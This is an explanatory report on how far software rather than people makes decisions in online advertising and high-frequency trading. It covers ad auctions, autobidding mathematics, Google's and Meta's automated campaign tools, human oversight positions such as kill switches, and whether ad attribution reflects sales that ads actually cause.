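# Algorithms and human judgement in online advertising and high-frequency trading

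## Which decisions are automated, and how fast they are made

Online advertising businesses show paid messages to people who use websites, apps and search engines. High-frequency trading is the automated buying and selling of shares and other financial contracts, in which speed, measured in millionths of a second, is a main source of profit. The two industries have little commercial connection, but both depend on software that makes enormous numbers of small decisions without human approval, while people remain answerable for the results. How much those people can still control depends on which decisions they have kept and whether they can act in time.

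### One advertisement and one share trade

Suppose a shoe shop in Dublin wants to sell running shoes online. Its marketing manager decides what counts as success (a sale that costs no more than €15 in advertising), how much to spend (€500 a day) and who may see the ad (adults in Ireland, but nobody who is reading about gambling). She also approves a picture and a slogan. She leaves the price of each showing to automated bidding, software that sets the advertiser's bid in every auction to meet the goal and the budget. The ad platform checks the ad, largely with software, before letting it run. The publisher of a news site decides where on the page an ad may go, the lowest price it will take, and which products it refuses to advertise.

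Some days later a man opens an article on that site. His browser requests an ad, which starts an automatic ad auction. The exchange's software selects which bidders to invite. The shop's bidding software checks that the campaign is eligible, estimates how likely this man is to buy shoes, and chooses a bid. The auction software picks the winning ad and sets the price the advertiser pays, and the ad appears. Selling this impression, a single showing of one ad to one person, took about a tenth of a second, and no person made any decision after the man opened the page. On Friday the manager reads a report covering several hundred thousand impressions and decides whether to carry on, change the target or pause the campaign.

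The manager of a London pension fund, for example, might decide to buy 200,000 shares in a company. A trader at the fund picks one of her broker's algorithms, tells it to finish by the end of the day, and sets a top price of £10.20 a share. This large instruction is the parent order. The algorithm splits it into several hundred child orders and decides the size, timing, price and exchange for each. Before a child order leaves the broker, an automatic check called a pre-trade control compares it with limits that the broker's risk staff chose earlier. The exchange's software then looks for a match in the order book, its list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and time.

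The match is an offer to sell 300 shares at £10.05, posted a few thousandths of a second ago by a high-frequency trading firm's software. The firm is a market maker, which means it continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Once the trade goes through, the firm's software decides whether to raise its other prices, since somebody is evidently buying, and its competitors' software decides whether to raise theirs.

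Nobody at the fund, the broker, the market maker or the exchange chose to make this trade at this price and time, but people can still interrupt the process. The fund's trader can cancel the rest of the parent order. A risk manager at the market maker can use a kill switch, which cancels the firm's unfilled orders and stops it sending more. The exchange also has a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far too fast.

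### How much of each market works this way

Nearly all online advertising is bought and sold by machine. IAB's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), which the accountants PwC compile for the American trade body, shows that sellers in the United States took $162.4 billion in 2025 through "programmatic", or automated, channels and $18.0 billion by other means, an automated share of 90%. Both figures leave out search advertising, worth another $114.2 billion. Search engines also sell most of their ad space by auction, so the share including search is probably nearer 94%. Without search, the share in the same series fell from 89% in 2021 to 84% in 2023, before reaching 90% in 2025. For the whole world, EMARKETER's *Programmatic is driving growth in worldwide display ad spending* (2025) forecasts that 90.0% of display spending will be programmatic in 2026, up from 51.7% in 2014.

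These percentages overstate what software decides. IAB's definition of programmatic includes deals in which the buyer and seller have fixed the price, and sometimes the quantity, in advance, and software only carries out the deal. Such deals are common. In *Programmatic Advertising Forecast and Trends H1 2026*, Wurmser (2026) expects American programmatic spending to pass $200 billion this year and most automated purchases to go through direct deals.

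Automation is harder to measure in trading, because authorities count different things. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, uses a very wide definition. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a note by the law firm CMS, explains that trading is algorithmic if a computer determines even one parameter of an order, beyond merely routing it. Under this definition, ESMA considers professional trading without algorithms to be the exception.

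Japan publishes better numbers on a narrower group. The Financial Services Agency's *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025) covers the country's 55 registered high-speed traders. In the first half of 2025, they sent about three quarters of all new orders for shares listed in Tokyo and about 85% of all cancellations, but accounted for only about a third of the value traded. On the Osaka derivatives exchange, they sent about 99% of new orders and made about 65% of executions. Their share of orders is larger than their share of trading because software withdraws most of their orders as prices move, before they trade. If each order or cancellation counts as a decision, high-speed traders make most of the decisions in the Tokyo share market. These figures exclude slower algorithms, like the one the pension fund used.

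In India, algorithms made 57% of trades in ordinary shares in April 2025, according to National Stock Exchange figures quoted in NiftyTrader's *Algos Take Over*. *On the way out?* (Mampatta, 2026) reports that orders placed through a broker's dealer fell from over 60% of share turnover to about 25% in eleven years. That fall does not measure automation, because a customer who places an order on a phone bypasses the dealer but still makes the decision herself.

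General-purpose AI agents, which companies have recently begun to adopt, make almost none of these decisions. Trading firms use older, narrower kinds of software to handle their orders. In a 2026 survey of 196 British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% were already deploying AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Even with future plans included, fewer than one in ten expected agents to take high-impact actions such as executing trades.

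### Five layers of decision

It helps to sort the decisions in the two examples into five layers.

| Layer | The shoe ad | The share trade | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Sales at €15 or less in advertising | 200,000 shares by the end of the day | People |
| Limits | Budget, audience, excluded pages | Top price, largest order allowed | Mainly people |
| Model or rule | How to estimate a purchase and turn the estimate into a bid | How to split, time and price the child orders | People and software |
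| Individual choice | This bid for this man's attention | This order at this price, now | Software |
| Stop | Pausing the campaign | Calling off the order, kill switch, circuit breaker | Mainly people, with some automatic triggers |

Engineers and software both shape the models used in advertising. Engineers choose the data, decide what a model should predict and test the result. A training program sets the model's internal numbers, of which there may be millions. Some trading rules are short enough for a person to write out in full, while others are learned from data in the same way as the advertising models.

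Much confusion about automation comes from failing to distinguish between the layers. A critic who says that no person chose to show that man that ad is right, but so is the shop's manager when she says that she controls her campaign, because they are talking about different layers.

The division between human and automated decisions can also change. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has told advertisers that it plans to hand placement exclusions to an automated system, according to EMARKETER's *Meta shifts campaign control from marketers to AI*. Until now, advertisers could refuse to appear between short videos, for instance, or keep a campaign off one of Meta's apps altogether. Under the plan, for which Meta has given no date, the software would make that choice based on where it expects the ad to perform best. The model would then make a decision that people used to make when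 they set its limits. The advertiser's stated goal would have to cover more, because an instruction to get sales at low cost doesn't specify what the ad should appear beside.

### In, on and over the loop

People who write about automation describe the human's position using the term "loop", usually without defining it precisely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define the positions more clearly by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, the person is in the loop. If the system carries on but the person could step in and change the result, the person is on the loop.

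A human is "in the loop" when they must approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, a platform may hold back a doubtful ad until a reviewer clears it. A trader has the same role when a soft block, which is a warning, holds an order until he dismisses it. (He cannot override a hard block, which stops the order.) Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate even when it has become routine, so the label doesn't show that anyone thought about the decision. ESMA similarly treats trading as algorithmic even when a person intervenes before the order goes out, because the algorithm may already have chosen the price.

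A human on the loop watches a running system and can intervene, but the system acts without waiting for them. The shoe shop's manager is on the loop if she spends launch day watching a dashboard and can press pause. The market maker's risk manager is on the loop whenever he is watching the firm's positions and can use a kill switch.

A human over the loop sets goals and limits in advance and reviews results afterwards. For example, a manager sets a budget on Monday and reads the report on Friday, or a risk committee caps how many shares an algorithm may hold and reviews the losses each month. Baum and Laux classify these activities as the anticipatory and asynchronous forms of "on the loop". A separate term is useful because neither activity can change the impression or order that is going through at that moment.

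The answer also depends on which decision is meant, as Baum and Laux point out. Their example is a self-driving car whose emergency braking is too quick for any passenger to correct, although a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Similarly, the risk manager is on the loop for the morning's trading as a whole, because he can end it, but at best over the loop for any single order.

### Speed and volume

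A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light changes. An ad auction takes about a tenth of a second, so it is over before a person could react. Trading is thousands of times faster. When a price moves, several firms' computers may race to trade against the same out-of-date offer, and a typical race lasts about ten millionths of a second, or about 1/25,000 of the person's reaction time.

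Firms that compete on latency, the delay between an event and a system's response to it, rent space for their servers beside the exchange's own because light travels only about three kilometres in ten millionths of a second. In Tokyo, high-speed traders whose servers are elsewhere send less than 1% of all orders, according to the Financial Services Agency.

Speed rules out approval in advance. Volume limits what people can do afterwards. Take a platform that shows a billion impressions a day, and suppose it wants someone to spend ten seconds on one in every thousand:

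- 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000,000 impressions to check
- 1,000,000 × 10 seconds = 10,000,000 seconds of work
- 10,000,000 ÷ 28,800 seconds in an eight-hour shift ≈ 347 people

If a company served a billion ad impressions a day, reviewing one in a thousand for ten seconds each would take about 350 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. A large company could afford that, but reviewing every impression would take about 350,000 people. The small sample would also make rare faults hard to catch. A fault that affects one impression in a million would spoil a thousand a day. Reviewers would see about one of these, after the ad had already run, and would have ten seconds to recognise the fault.

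The same calculation for a stock exchange gives a similar headcount, but the checks would come too late. The Tokyo exchange's system could handle about 830 million orders a day in mid-2026, and *Tokyo Stock Exchange to double order-processing capacity amid market boom* (Do, 2026) reported a plan to raise that to about 1.5 billion by November. At 830 million, about 42,000 orders would arrive every second of the five-and-a-half-hour trading day. Checking one in a thousand for ten seconds each would occupy some 420 people for the whole session. More staff would not solve the delay, because each check would still take a million times as long as the race the order was meant to win, and another 420,000 orders would arrive during it.

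### What one bad decision costs

A single display impression usually costs between a fraction of a cent and a few cents, so if the software chooses badly, the advertiser loses almost nothing and the viewer sees a dull ad. Repeated errors add up, however. Overpaying by a fifth of a cent on each of a billion impressions a day wastes $2 million daily, even though no individual purchase looks wrong. Some harms exist only across many impressions. If software shows a job advertisement mostly to men, each man sees a proper ad, and only someone who compares the totals will find the problem. Advertising faults can therefore go unnoticed for months.

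Trading faults tend to become obvious, but often too late to prevent losses. According to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026), Americans traded shares worth $1.1 trillion on an average day in 2025. That is roughly $47 million a second over the regular session. In a market that busy, a firm's mistaken orders fill as readily as its intended ones, and the firm must pay for what it buys. In August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, put faulty software into use and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Outside investors had to rescue it within days.

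## How an ad is chosen, bid for and priced

Before the Dublin shoe shop's ad could appear, software had to collect the ads that could fill the space, predict how the man would respond to them, rank them and charge the winner. On Google's and Meta's platforms, the company that runs the auction also offers the software that bids in it.

### From request to ranking

The man's browser sends some context with its request. For a search ad, Google's software considers the search terms, location, device and time of day, according to Google's *About Ad Rank*.

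Next, the software has to pick candidates from the tens of millions of ads available on Facebook and Instagram, far too many to assess carefully. Meta uses a fast first stage, called retrieval, to cut them to a few thousand, which larger, slower models then rank. An ad discarded during retrieval cannot win, however much its advertiser would have paid. Meta introduced its current retrieval system, Andromeda, in December 2024. It arranges ads in a hierarchy of groups, so the software can discard a whole group without examining every ad in it.

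For each remaining ad, a model predicts how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a site or buy something, which the industry calls a conversion. Instagram tells its users that the prediction may draw on their activity both on and off Meta's apps, and that the models improve as people view ads, click and buy. Other models score the ad's quality, using signs such as how often people hide it and whether its language is sensational.

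The ranking score combines these numbers. In simplified form:

- score = bid × predicted action rate + quality

Suppose the shoe shop bids €15 for a sale and the model gives this man a 0.2% chance of buying. The first part of the shop's score is then 3 cents. A hotel bids €60 for a booking, but the model gives him only a 0.04% chance of booking, so the hotel gets 2.4 cents. The shop is ahead, although the hotel bid four times as much. If the platform deducts a cent from the shop's score for quality because people often hide its ad, the hotel wins. The prediction matters as much as the bid. If the model had wrongly put the man's chance of buying at 0.3%, the first part of the shop's score would have risen by half, to 4.5 cents.

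Google also sets minimum thresholds for Ad Rank, its score for search ads. In Google's example, seven advertisers score 80, 50, 30, 10, −10, −30 and −35. An ad needs a score of at least 0 to appear at all and at least 40 to appear above the search results. Two ads therefore go at the top, two go lower down and three don't appear, even if there is room for them.

### What the winner pays

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the shop bids 3 cents and the hotel 2.4, the shop pays 2.4. The shop's best bid is what the impression is worth to it, because its bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays. If an impression is worth 3 cents to the shop, bidding 4 would only add impressions that cost more than they are worth. Bidding 2 would lose impressions that the shop could have bought for less than 3. Economists call an auction truthful when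 a bidder's best bid is what the item is worth to them.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. A shop that bids its full value gains nothing by winning, so it has to guess what the others will bid and bid slightly more. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, reports that Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019 and Twitter did the same for mobile apps in 2020.

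Search pages have several ad positions to sell at once. Under the standard extension of the second-price rule, each advertiser pays the bid of the one ranked just below. This version isn't truthful, because an advertiser can sometimes do better by bidding less than a click is worth to it and taking a cheaper position. Google tells advertisers that they often pay less than they bid, which fits a second-price rule, but it also describes two departures from that rule. Two ads with similar scores have similar chances of winning, and as the gap between their scores widens, the advertiser with the higher score wins more reliably but may pay more per click.

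### Bidding with a budget

Advertisers used to set a bid for each group of search terms. Now over 70% of advertisers on platforms such as Google depend on automated bidding, according to figures from the ad-technology company Topsort quoted in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026).

The bidding software has a mathematical problem to solve. Number the auctions j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let v be what an impression is worth to the advertiser, p its price, and x equal 1 if the software wins it and 0 if not. Then:

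- maximise the sum of v<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub> (total value)
- keep the sum of p<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub> at or below B (the budget)
- keep the sum of v<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub> at or above τ times the sum of p<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub> (the required return)

If τ is 4, every euro of advertising must bring in at least €4 of value. Cost appears only in the limits, so software with this goal has no reason to save money. It will spend up to a limit whenever spending buys any extra value at all. (Some systems maximise value minus cost instead, but that requires the advertiser to put a money value on each conversion.)

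In a second-price auction, the other bidders set the price of each impression. If bidding software with a budget and no required return had all the prices in advance, it would buy the impressions with the most value per euro first and work down the list until the money ran out. It would therefore buy every impression whose value v and price p satisfy v/p ≥ μ, for some cut-off μ. This is the same condition as v/μ ≥ p, so the software can bid v/μ on every impression. It then wins the impressions it would have picked and, because the auction is second-price, pays only p for each. The software can bid this way without having any prices in advance, as long as it has the multiplier μ.

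Suppose there are four impressions and a budget of €8, and the software uses a multiplier of 1.5.

| Impression | Value | Price | Value per euro | Bid (value ÷ 1.5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.67 | Wins, pays 4 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 2.0 | 4.00 | Wins, pays 3 |
| Third | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | 4.00 | Loses |
| Fourth | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.00 | Wins, pays 1 |

The software spends its whole €8 budget and gets a value of 19. The second and third impressions together would also have cost €8, for a value of only 12. Any multiplier between 1.2 and 2 gives the same result. If the multiplier is below 1.2, the software wins all four impressions, which cost €13. If it is above 2, the software loses the second impression as well and leaves €3 unspent.

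Real budgets rarely work out so exactly. *Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019) proved that, with one limit, the rule falls short of the best possible result by at most the value of two impressions and breaks the limit by at most two impressions, which is negligible in a campaign of several hundred thousand.

The software still has to find the multiplier while the auctions are going on. Aggarwal and colleagues' survey describes a simple method, which Balseiro and Gur proposed in 2019. After each auction, the software compares what it paid with the average it can afford per auction. If it paid more, it raises the multiplier, which lowers later bids, and if it paid less, it lowers the multiplier, though never below 1.

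In the example, a budget of €8 over four auctions allows €2 per auction. The multiplier starts at 1, rises by 0.1 for every euro spent above that allowance and falls by 0.1 for every euro below it. The software bids €10 for the first impression and pays €4, which is €2 over, so the multiplier rises to 1.2. It bids €5 for the second and pays €3, so the multiplier rises to 1.3. It bids €4.62 for the third and loses, so it spends nothing and the multiplier falls to 1.1. It then bids €2.73 for the fourth and pays €1. It has bought the same three impressions without being given any price in advance.

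If the adjustment is too small, the software can bid more than it has left. At 0.01 per euro, the multiplier would have reached only 1.03 by the third auction, and the software would have bid €5.83 for an ad slot priced at €5 when only €1 of its budget remained. Over many auctions, such errors average out. If values and prices follow a stable pattern, the total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of auctions, so a campaign a hundred times longer loses about a tenth as much per auction. If the pattern can change in any way, no such guarantee is possible. Budget control also fails in practice. On 23 April 2024, Meta's systems used up daily budgets within hours across thousands of accounts, according to the trade site PPC Land.

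### Adding a required return

A target cost per sale changes the formula but still gives a bid proportional to value. If the target is T and there is no budget, Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta's formula comes to:

- bid = (T + 1/α) × predicted sales

Here α is a positive number that the software adjusts in the same way as the multiplier. Since 1/α is always above zero, the software bids more than T for a sale. It can do this because the target is an average. If the shoe shop's software gets one sale for €9, it can pay €21 for the next and still average €15. A manager who asks for sales at €15 may not realise that this allows a sale at €21.

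Averages can also mislead an advertiser. Google's *Answering Your Top Questions About Performance Max* warns that the software's decisions are based on marginal return, meaning what the next euro spent would bring in. A channel where sales are cheap on average may have no more cheap sales left, so moving money into it could make the campaign worse.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Promotion Mode Beta, Smart Bidding Exploration Expands* reports a change at Google in August 2026 to some campaigns that were spending their whole budget and getting sales for less than their target. A campaign with a target of $10 per sale, for example, might have been getting sales at $5. Google announced that the cost per sale would drift towards $10 unless the advertiser lowered the target. On a budget of $500, an advertiser who forgot to lower it could get 50 sales instead of 100. In the textbook problem,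 software with a fixed budget should choose the cheaper sales. Google said its aim was more predictable results, in line with the targets that advertisers had entered.

First-price auctions need different bidding software. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved that their bidding formula is optimal if and only if the auction is truthful, and first-price auctions are not. In the four-impression example, the same winning bids would cost €12.67 under a first-price rule, well over the budget. The software has to estimate the lowest bid likely to win each impression, and the best bid is not a fixed fraction of the impression's value.

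### When every bidder is automated

If all the advertisers use automated bidding, each program's bids set the prices that the others face. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta compared the total value in such a market with what a central planner could achieve by assigning every impression without an auction. They defined value as the most that advertisers could pay within their own limits. They proved that at equilibrium, when no program can do better by changing its own bids, total value is at least half of the planner's total.

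A small example shows how nearly half the possible value can be lost. Shop A values one impression at €10 and another at €1. Shop B values the first at nothing and the second at €10. Each has told its software only that total spending must not exceed total value. A gets the first impression for nothing, because nobody else wants it. Its software now has €10 of slack, so it multiplies its values by 11 and bids €11 for the second impression. B's software bids €10 and can't go higher, since paying €11 for something worth €10 would break its limit. A wins and pays €10. The total value is €11, but it would have been €20 if B had won the second impression. If A valued that impression even less, the total would fall towards half of the possible €20.

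Nobody's software has malfunctioned here. A's program used a bargain on one impression to overpay for another, exactly as its instructions allowed.

Later researchers looked for ways to raise the guarantee. One way is for the platform to set minimum prices from its own estimates of what each impression is worth to each advertiser. If the estimates are never too high and always at least 80% of the true value, the guarantee rises from 50% to about 83%, by the formula in Aggarwal and colleagues' survey. In the example, a minimum price of 8 would use up most of A's slack, and B would get the impression it wanted. The platform's income would also rise, from 10 to at least 16. Choosing randomly between close bids also raises the guarantee slightly when there are two bidders. Google's rule for ads with similar scores looks a little like this, though Google doesn't give raising the guarantee as its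 reason.

Results for first-price auctions depend heavily on the assumptions. If advertisers have only a required return and every program multiplies its values by a single number, no value is lost at equilibrium. If they also have budgets, the guarantee can disappear completely, as Kroll and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. They prove better results for programs that maximise value minus cost within a budget: at least 50% of the best outcome in second-price auctions, 46% in first-price auctions and 39% under the search-page rule that each advertiser pays the next bid below its own.

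The bidding programs may never reach an equilibrium. The survey describes 2024 work by Paes Leme and co-authors, who found that two simple programs can settle in either of two states depending on where they start, and that three can cycle forever. The guarantee of half the best value doesn't always require the programs to settle. The survey reports that it still holds in markets where they use the learning method from *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023), which keeps to each advertiser's limits.

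It is also hard to tell an advertiser what target to enter when the market has several possible equilibria. The shoe shop's manager might wonder whether to enter €12 a sale when she would accept €15. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) explains that it is difficult even to define a rule for honest reporting, because the effect of a false target depends on which equilibrium the market reaches.

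These percentages are worst cases, and a real market may do far better. They also depend on the predicted values being correct, and on the big platforms the auctioneer makes those predictions.

### What Performance Max and Advantage+ decide

Bidding is now one of several decisions that advertisers can hand over to software together. Google's version is Performance Max, a single campaign that can run on Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and Google's other outlets. The advertiser supplies a budget, a goal, some text and pictures, and hints about likely customers. Google's software decides where to compete, which headline and image to combine, and what to bid (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Performance Max*). The advertiser can choose between only two bidding goals, the most conversions or the highest conversion value, each with an optional target.

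The software can look beyond the hints. If the shoe shop says its customers are runners, the software may still show the ad to anyone it predicts will buy. Google's *About Performance Max campaigns* adds that the software can write headlines, make videos and, if the advertiser leaves the setting on, send people to a different page of the shop's website.

Meta's package is Advantage+. Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads* lists three requirements for a campaign to qualify: automated budget, audience and placements. A campaign that turns off any of them loses the status, according to PPC Land. The shoe shop could still limit its ads to adults in Ireland, because location and minimum age remain firm limits, but most other audience choices become suggestions. By the second quarter of 2026, advertisers were spending on Meta's automated campaigns at a rate of more than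 $75 billion a year, nearly a third of Meta's advertising revenue.

In 2025 and 2026, the two companies moved in opposite directions on control.

Google later gave advertisers back some control. Buyers had complained about Performance Max from the start, and Digiday's *Google quietly gives ground on PMax controls* quotes one as saying "You could not trust it". During 2025 Google let advertisers exclude search terms from each campaign and began to show them how much each channel contributed. In March 2026 it let them exclude their own customer lists, to avoid paying to reach people who might have bought anyway, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds New Performance Max Controls And Reporting Features*. In November it began testing exclusions by household income, Rijo (2026) reports in *Google opens PMax household income exclusions to select advertisers*.

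Google made its biggest concession in October 2026, when it let advertisers give a channel low priority and cap its share of the daily budget. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google Ads lets PMax advertisers set Search partner spend to 0%*, Google's advertising liaison said advertisers could set spending on partner search sites to zero. The controls are still coarse because Google treats Search, YouTube, Gmail, Discover and Maps as one channel, so advertisers cannot use them to favour Search over YouTube. Google also promises only its best effort to keep to a cap.

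Meta mostly took control away from advertisers. In January 2025 it stopped them from excluding people by detailed interests. That October it introduced a setting that allows up to 5% of spending on each placement the advertiser would otherwise exclude. PPC Land describes this as a default, while Meta's *Version 24.0* presents it as an option and says advertisers can still exclude placements fully. By May 2026 Meta had stopped advertisers from creating new campaigns of its older types.

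In August 2026, some advertisers reported that the placement controls were disappearing from their accounts, a change EMARKETER had described as planned. PPC Land reports that advertisers can instead lower their bid for a placement by up to 90%. This is much weaker than an exclusion, because a bid cut from 3 cents to 0.3 cents can still win a space that few others want, and those may be the spaces the advertiser hoped to avoid.

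Meta did restore one choice to advertisers, who had found that AI changes to their ads were switched back on with each new campaign. Since March 2026, Meta has remembered when they opt out, a spokesperson told Marketing Brew (*How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation*, 2026). But from 30 October 2026, Meta's terms make advertisers solely responsible for the edits its AI makes to their ads, according to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026).

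### Meta's plan for full automation

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has described a future in which a business states its objective, connects a bank account and leaves the rest to Meta, including the ad itself, Social Media Today reports. Keegan writes in *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026* that the plan was for an advertiser to supply only a product image and a budget. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2025 that this could happen by the end of 2026.

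With less than a month to go, Meta has automated the buying of ads much more fully than the making of them. Advantage+ already chooses audiences, placements and bids. In June 2026 Meta announced an "end-to-end" set of tools for making ads, and *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) describes them as needing only context and guidance from the advertiser. But part of what Meta announced, a creative platform, was only due in the following months, according to the Greek trade site advertising.gr. A person still works on the ad in the studio that Meta showed in October, which helps marketers make different versions of a video by changing its sound, length, captions or ending, as MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) reports.

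Demand may also limit automation. Media buyers told Marketing Brew in April that full automation was probably much further off than the end of the year. One agency head said that most of his clients worried about the legal risks of AI-generated images, though his agency used AI agents outside Meta's systems to vary the wording of ads.

General-purpose AI agents are also starting to buy ads by operating advertising accounts. They create campaigns and change settings, while older bidding models still compute each bid. PPC Land reports that in April 2026 Meta began letting outside agents create campaigns directly. In October Meta added its own agents to Ads Manager, the tool advertisers use to run campaigns, according to Engage's *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager* (2026). Google is testing a similar assistant that analyses results and suggests changes.

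It is much less clear how many campaigns agents run. Meta says 8 million advertisers use its AI creative tools, but those tools generate or alter ads rather than run campaigns. If agents spread, they will take over decisions about budgets and audiences that even Performance Max and Advantage+ leave to the advertiser.

### Does automation do better than people?

There is good reason to expect software to bid better than a person who sets one bid for a group of search terms, because software can adjust the bid for each searcher's device, location and recent behaviour. However, most of the published numbers on how well it performs come from the companies that sell the ads.

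Google's *Ads Success Guide* claims, based on internal studies, that advertisers who use Performance Max get 18% more conversions on average at a similar cost. Meta's best evidence comes from 15 A/B tests it ran in 2022, which compared Advantage+ shopping campaigns with the advertisers' usual campaigns. The Advantage+ campaigns had a 12% lower cost per purchase. Meta also says that advertisers who turned on AI targeting features in its creative tools got a 22% higher return on their spending, and that automated placements cut the cost per action by 11.7%.

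The A/B tests deserve the most weight because both versions run under the same market conditions. A before-and-after figure like the 22% is weaker, since an advertiser who tries a new tool may well change other things at the same time. But even the A/B tests compare more automation with less, rather than software with people, because an advertiser's usual campaign on Meta already runs through Meta's predictions and auction.

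Some of the figures have no manually run group for comparison. At an industry festival in June 2026, for example, Meta reported a return of $4.13 for every advertising dollar across more than a million campaigns. All of these results also depend on the platforms' own counts of conversions, which include sales that might have happened without the ad. In August 2025, a former Meta product manager alleged that the company had counted shipping fees and taxes as revenue, overstating the return on one product, Shops ads, by 17% to 19%. Meta has not publicly resolved the allegation, according to PPC Land.

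## Whether automated ad delivery causes sales

Bidding software normally learns from the same conversion counts that platforms report to advertisers. Those counts usually include everyone who bought after seeing or clicking the ad, so the software gets better at finding people who are about to buy, whether or not the ad causes the purchase.

### Credit and cause

Attribution is the practice of assigning credit for a sale to the ads that came before it. The simplest rule, last-touch attribution, gives all the credit to the last ad. An ad's incremental effect is the sales it causes, meaning those that would not have happened without it. This effect is hard to measure because, as *Explaining incrementality* (Rijo, 2026) points out, nobody can observe what would have happened if the campaign had not run. The Dublin shoe shop may know that a man saw its ad and bought shoes, but it can't see what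 he would have done without the ad.

Suppose the shop can advertise to 1,000 regular customers or to 1,000 newcomers. Each regular has a 10% chance of buying this month, with or without the ad. Each newcomer has a 1% chance, which the ad raises to 3%. Either way, the shop pays 3 cents per showing to show each person the ad ten times, and each sale brings in €60. The platform credits the ad with every purchase by someone who saw it.

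| | Regular customers | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the ads | €300 | €300 |
| Sales credited to the ad | 100 | 30 |
| Reported cost per sale | €3 | €10 |
| Reported return per euro | €20 | €6 |
| Sales the ad caused | 0 | 20 |
| True cost per extra sale | No extra sales | €15 |
| True return per euro | €0 | €4 |

The platform's report makes the regulars look more than three times as good a buy as the newcomers, but the €300 spent on the regulars produced no extra sales. Software that multiplies a bid of €15 per sale by the predicted chance of a sale would value a regular at €1.50 and a newcomer at 45 cents. If it instead used the amount by which the ad raises that chance, it would value a regular at nothing and a newcomer at 30 cents. *Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022) gives the bidding rule that an advertiser should never pay more for an ad than the ad adds to gross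 profit. Predicting more accurately who will buy doesn't fix the problem and may make it worse, because the software would pick out the regulars more reliably.

Attribution can also give an ad too little credit. If a woman sees the shoe ad on Instagram and later clicks a search ad for the same shop, a last-click rule credits only the search ad. According to IAB UK's *Measurement 360*, a white paper by Meta, such rules credit other channels with 31% of the conversions that Meta's ads cause. Meta has an obvious interest in that figure, but last-click rules do ignore earlier ads that contributed to a sale.

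### What happened when eBay switched its ads off

The best-known test of whether ads cause sales predates today's automated campaigns. In 2012 the auction site eBay was spending heavily on search ads, including ads that appeared when people searched for "eBay". *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that the company first dropped the ads on its own name from Yahoo and MSN, keeping them on Google for comparison. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free search results, since people who search for a company's name generally already intend to visit its site.

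eBay tested ads on other searches, such as those for a type of guitar, by switching them off on Google in about 30% of America's 210 television market areas for roughly two months and comparing sales there with sales elsewhere. A conventional calculation from past spending and sales had put the return on these ads above 1,600%, even after adjusting for differences between areas and dates. The estimate from the experiment was −63%, a loss of 63 cents on every dollar spent. The margin of error was wide, but the whole range, from −124% to −3%, was negative.

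The average combined two kinds of customer. The ads led new and infrequent users to buy more, but most of the money was spent on frequent users, who would have come anyway.

eBay was already a household name, and the experiments measured short-term sales. An unknown shoe shop has far fewer people looking for it by name, so it shouldn't conclude that its own search ads are worthless. It can conclude that a high reported return is weak evidence that they work.

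### Hundreds of experiments at Facebook

Experiments are inconvenient to run, so advertisers would much rather estimate the effect of their ads by adjusting non-experimental data. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether this gives the right answer, using 663 large experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. Each experiment had a randomly chosen control group that could not see the ads, which provided a trustworthy estimate of their effect.

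They then ignored the control groups and tried to recover the same effects by comparing people who saw an ad with people who were eligible but didn't see it. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics of each user, including Facebook's prediction of how likely that person was to convert. They used matching, which compares people who had similar chances of seeing the ad, and double machine learning, which also models how likely each person was to convert.

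The results below are median lifts. Lift is the percentage by which an ad raises the conversion rate above what it would have been without the ad.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying or registering | 5% | 24% | 64% |

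For the final steps, the better method's median estimate was nearly five times too high. This is because people who spend more time online both see more ads and buy more, and because the platform deliberately shows ads to people likely to respond. It selects them using information from the moment of the auction, most of which it doesn't keep. Gordon and colleagues therefore blame the data more than the models, and they doubt that advertisers, who have less data than Facebook, could do better.

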